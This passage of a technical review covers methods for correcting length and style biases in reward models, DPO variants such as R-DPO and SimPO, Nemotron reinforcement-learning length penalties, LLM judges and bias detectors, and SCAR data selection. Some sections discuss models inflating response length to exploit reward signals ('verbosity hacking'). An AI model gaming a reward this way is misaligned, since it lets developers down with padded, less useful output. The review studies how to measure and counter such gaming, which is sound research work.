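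Most of that improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. Disagreement fell by only 3.4 points for length, and it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues call these increases overcorrection, since the reward models had already favored structure about as often as people did and sycophancy slightly less often.

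The design makes overcorrection likely because the added feature always appears in the losing answer. If the feature is a list, for example, a reward model can learn to penalize lists, when the aim is for it to score them as people would. Adding the feature to some winning answers too would make the model less likely to learn this penalty.

### Length terms in preference optimization

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so the length correction has to go into the training loss. DPO treats the increase in a response's probability since the start of training as its reward:

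r(x, y) = c × log [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)]

Here p₀ is the starting model and c is a constant. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) introduces R-DPO, which adds the difference in length between the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ[r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) + α(|y_w| − |y_l|)]

The bars give a response's length in tokens. When the preferred response is longer, the added term already accounts for part of the preference, so the pair changes the model less. Suppose α is 0.01 and the two responses differ by 100 tokens. At the start of training, ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5, while R-DPO gives this pair 0.27 if the preferred response is longer and 0.73 if it is shorter. The paper reports better length-controlled results. But the term depends only on length, so it also gives less weight to pairs in which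 the extra text was useful.

SimPO changes the reward itself. As *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) sets out, it drops the starting model and uses the average log probability per token:

r(x, y) = (c / |y|) × log p(y | x)

*SimPO* (2024) divides the reward by response length and requires the preferred response to lead by a set margin. The paper reports that removing the division hurt results more than removing any other part of the method. Without it, rewards rose strongly with length, and the trained model gave the longer response a higher reward even when the shorter one was preferred. Dividing by length removes only the direct effect of length, as it does for the probability scores used in data selection.

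### Length control in recent training runs

Nvidia's reports on its open Nemotron models show how a developer uses length control. During reinforcement learning for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and a reward model compared them in pairs and gave scores from 1 to 5. Responses quickly grew longer. Nvidia's researchers distinguish this from exploiting the reward model, because most of the growth was in the model's reasoning, which the reward model did not receive.

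They added a correction based on how each response's length compares with the others for the same prompt. The shortest gets a weight of 1 and the longest a weight of 0:

wᵢ = 1 − (ℓᵢ − ℓ_min) / (ℓ_max − ℓ_min)

Subtracting the group's average weight keeps the total reward unchanged. The final reward is

Rᵢ = base rewardᵢ + 0.5 × (wᵢ − average w) for reasoning + 0.5 × (wᵢ − average w) for the answer

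In a group of four answers of 200, 300, 400 and 600 tokens, the adjustments for answer length would be about +0.22, +0.09, −0.03 and −0.28. The response with the shortest reasoning and the one with the shortest answer can each earn another half point, but only if its base reward is at or above the group's 80th percentile. This condition limits the incentive to write short, poor responses.

Nvidia's researchers report that verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy. That figure doesn't separate reasoning from answers, so it may be a poor measure of how wordy the final answers were. Comparing responses to the same prompt avoids penalizing a response for being long when the problem requires it. But the formula ignores how much the lengths differ. Answers of 400, 401, 402 and 404 tokens would get the same adjustments as those in the example, so a four-token difference could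 be worth half a point.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same adjustment and bonus. In October, Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) replaced the reward model's overall score with the average of its scores on each rubric and added a small penalty for long reasoning. The report doesn't isolate the effect of either change.

A month later, *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) reported that both reasoning and final answers had grown considerably longer. Nvidia strengthened the length penalties and, in its other training tasks, stopped excluding responses that exceeded the length limit. This controlled the growth, but alternately tightening and loosening the limits gave better accuracy while still keeping responses shorter. This suggests that no single penalty was right throughout training.

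Other researchers multiply the reward by a length factor instead of adding a penalty. This prevents an answer with zero reward from gaining any by being short, which an additive term can allow. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) uses this approach, again comparing each response with others to the same prompt. In its experiments with human-preference rewards, responses grew moderately at first and became shorter later in training.

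A correction can also lower the score the developer is trying to raise. *How2Everything* (2026) trained models to write step-by-step procedures. Some runs added a reward for staying close to the length of a reference procedure. The reference procedures averaged 97 tokens.

| Model | Length reward | Score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 43.5 | 98 |
| | No | 54.4 | 130 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 48.6 | 97 |
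| | No | 67.0 | 149 |

The researchers attribute the higher scores without the length reward to verbosity hacking. That may be largely right, but a longer procedure can also include more of the necessary steps, and the scores would look the same if the length reward had removed useful detail. Human ratings of the two sets of procedures would help distinguish these explanations.

### Correcting the judge

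When the scorer is a judge, the easiest correction is a better prompt. *Judging the Judges* compares nine strategies, including a plain prompt as the baseline, on five judges. It measures style bias on pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose, as the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose. It measures length bias in the same way, using answers that a model had expanded without adding new facts. The table also shows how often each judge agreed with people on MT-Bench with the plain prompt and with the combined strategy, in which the judge reasons step by step, grades five criteria and sees the answers in both orders.

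| Judge | Style bias | Length bias | Agreement, plain | Agreement, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 | 58.0% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 | 65.0% | 65.7% |

The combined strategy raised Claude's agreement with people by 11.5 points, but it also raised Claude's style bias from 0.68 to 0.73. Asking only for step-by-step reasoning reduced style bias more consistently, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87% on LLMBar, a test in which the worse answer is superficially appealing. No strategy reduced length bias in all the judges.

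In a small check in *Judging the Judges*, two people compared 30 pairs of answers and chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average. Four of the judge models chose it between 73% and 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53%. The paper therefore recommends giving all answers the same formatting before a judge compares them. A developer scoring SFT data could do the same by grading a plain-text copy of each response and training on the original. That would stop the judge from rewarding visible formatting, but it could still reward a confident tone or extra length.

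Grading the five criteria without the rest of the combined strategy changed agreement on MT-Bench by no more than about two points. This is weak evidence against separate criteria, because the judges still gave an overall verdict and didn't have to base it on the grades.

A second model can also review the judge's verdict. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (NeurIPS 2025), Yang, Bao and colleagues presented a detector that reads the answers and the verdict, writes an analysis of possible bias, and prompts the judge to reconsider if it finds any. They trained it on 1,670 analyses written by a stronger reasoning model.

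One test of length bias used school math problems. The correct option gave only the final answer, about 2 tokens long, and the wrong option gave about 139 tokens of reasoning. With an 8-billion-parameter detector, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 71.6% to 91.2%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's rose from 22.6% to 87.0%.

A detector could do well on this test by always siding with the shorter answer. Yang and colleagues checked for this with a set in which the longer answer was always right. A version trained only to label verdicts as biased or unbiased scored zero, while the version that wrote an analysis remained accurate. But the detector may have been solving the problems as well as detecting bias. Llama 3.1 8B reached 92% accuracy with the detector's help, although its consistency figures imply that before, it picked the correct option at most 52% of the time when both options showed their reasoning.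 An analysis that includes the right answer would explain such a large gain. Such an analysis would be harder to provide for an essay or a piece of advice.

A developer who has human preference data does not need to assume that length and quality are unrelated. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts a judge's stated probabilities until they match human choices within many groups of comparisons at once, including groups defined by which answer is longer. If a judge gives the longer answer an 80% chance of being preferred, but people choose it in 65% of such cases, the method would lower the probability toward 65%, not 50%. In tests on five datasets, it reduced these errors and improved the judge's predictions. Because it corrects the judge toward human choices, it would keep any length bias that people share with the judge.

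### Selecting for a consistent style

SCAR takes almost the opposite approach to the other corrections. It selects SFT responses that have a similar style, on the theory that a model learns more easily from consistent examples. Li and colleagues consider two aspects of style, linguistic form (such as sentence structure, punctuation and layout) and how predictable the content of a response is given the instruction.

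For the same instructions, they first compared human responses, a language model's rewrites of those responses, and a model's own answers. The rewrites kept the human content but were more uniform in form, and the model's own answers were also more predictable in content. GPT-4 graded samples for correctness. A Llama 3 judge measured length-controlled win rates for the chat models, and software ran the coding models' programs to test them.

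| Training responses | Chat: correctness grade | Chat: win rate | Coding: correctness grade | Coding: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.14 | 1.9% | 3.70 | 26.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrites | 4.00 | 3.6% | 3.70 | 29.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo answers | 4.16 | 5.7% | 3.45 | 31.0% |
| Llama 2 13B answers | 3.48 | 6.2% | 1.70 | 26.4% |

The coding results are better evidence for the theory than the chat results, because a judge's taste can't affect them. Rewriting human responses improved the trained model even though the correctness grade stayed the same. The coding results also show the theory's limits, since Llama 2's consistent but often wrong answers trained a model no better than the human responses did. In chat, the answers with the lowest correctness grade produced the highest win rate. The judge may have favored the style of another Llama model, and controlling for length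 would not remove that bias.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of consistency. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers are more alike than human ones, but they also have a particular style, which might be easier to learn from even in a dataset that isn't uniform.

The SCAR scorer has the same ambiguity. Li and colleagues trained it to rank a model's own answers above rewrites, and rewrites above human responses, using only pairs in which both responses passed a quality threshold. SCAR then scores each example separately, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring ones. It therefore gives higher scores to responses that resemble a chatbot's writing, which is a deliberate style bias by the definition used here.

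SCAR can still select useful data. It chose 10,000, 5,000 or 2,500 examples from a mixture of 320,000 to fine-tune OLMo-7B. The win rates were 5.4%, 5.6% and 4.1%, compared with 3.9% for the published model trained on the full mixture. For a larger coding model, 2,500 examples gave a score of 40.1, compared with 37.9 for the full 13,000.

Selecting the longest responses worked about as well as SCAR on a mixture of four kinds of synthetic chat data, but worse in the other settings. Li and colleagues point out that one of the four sources, Evol-Instruct, had consistently longer responses. Choosing the longest responses would therefore have drawn heavily on that source, making the selected data more uniform in style without measuring style.

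SCAR helps less when the data already has a uniform style. When GPT-3.5 Turbo had written all the coding responses, SCAR's results were typically within 1 to 3 points of those from other selection methods. SCAR also doesn't remove duplicates, so Li and colleagues recommend removing them first to keep the selection from filling up with copies of one high-scoring example.
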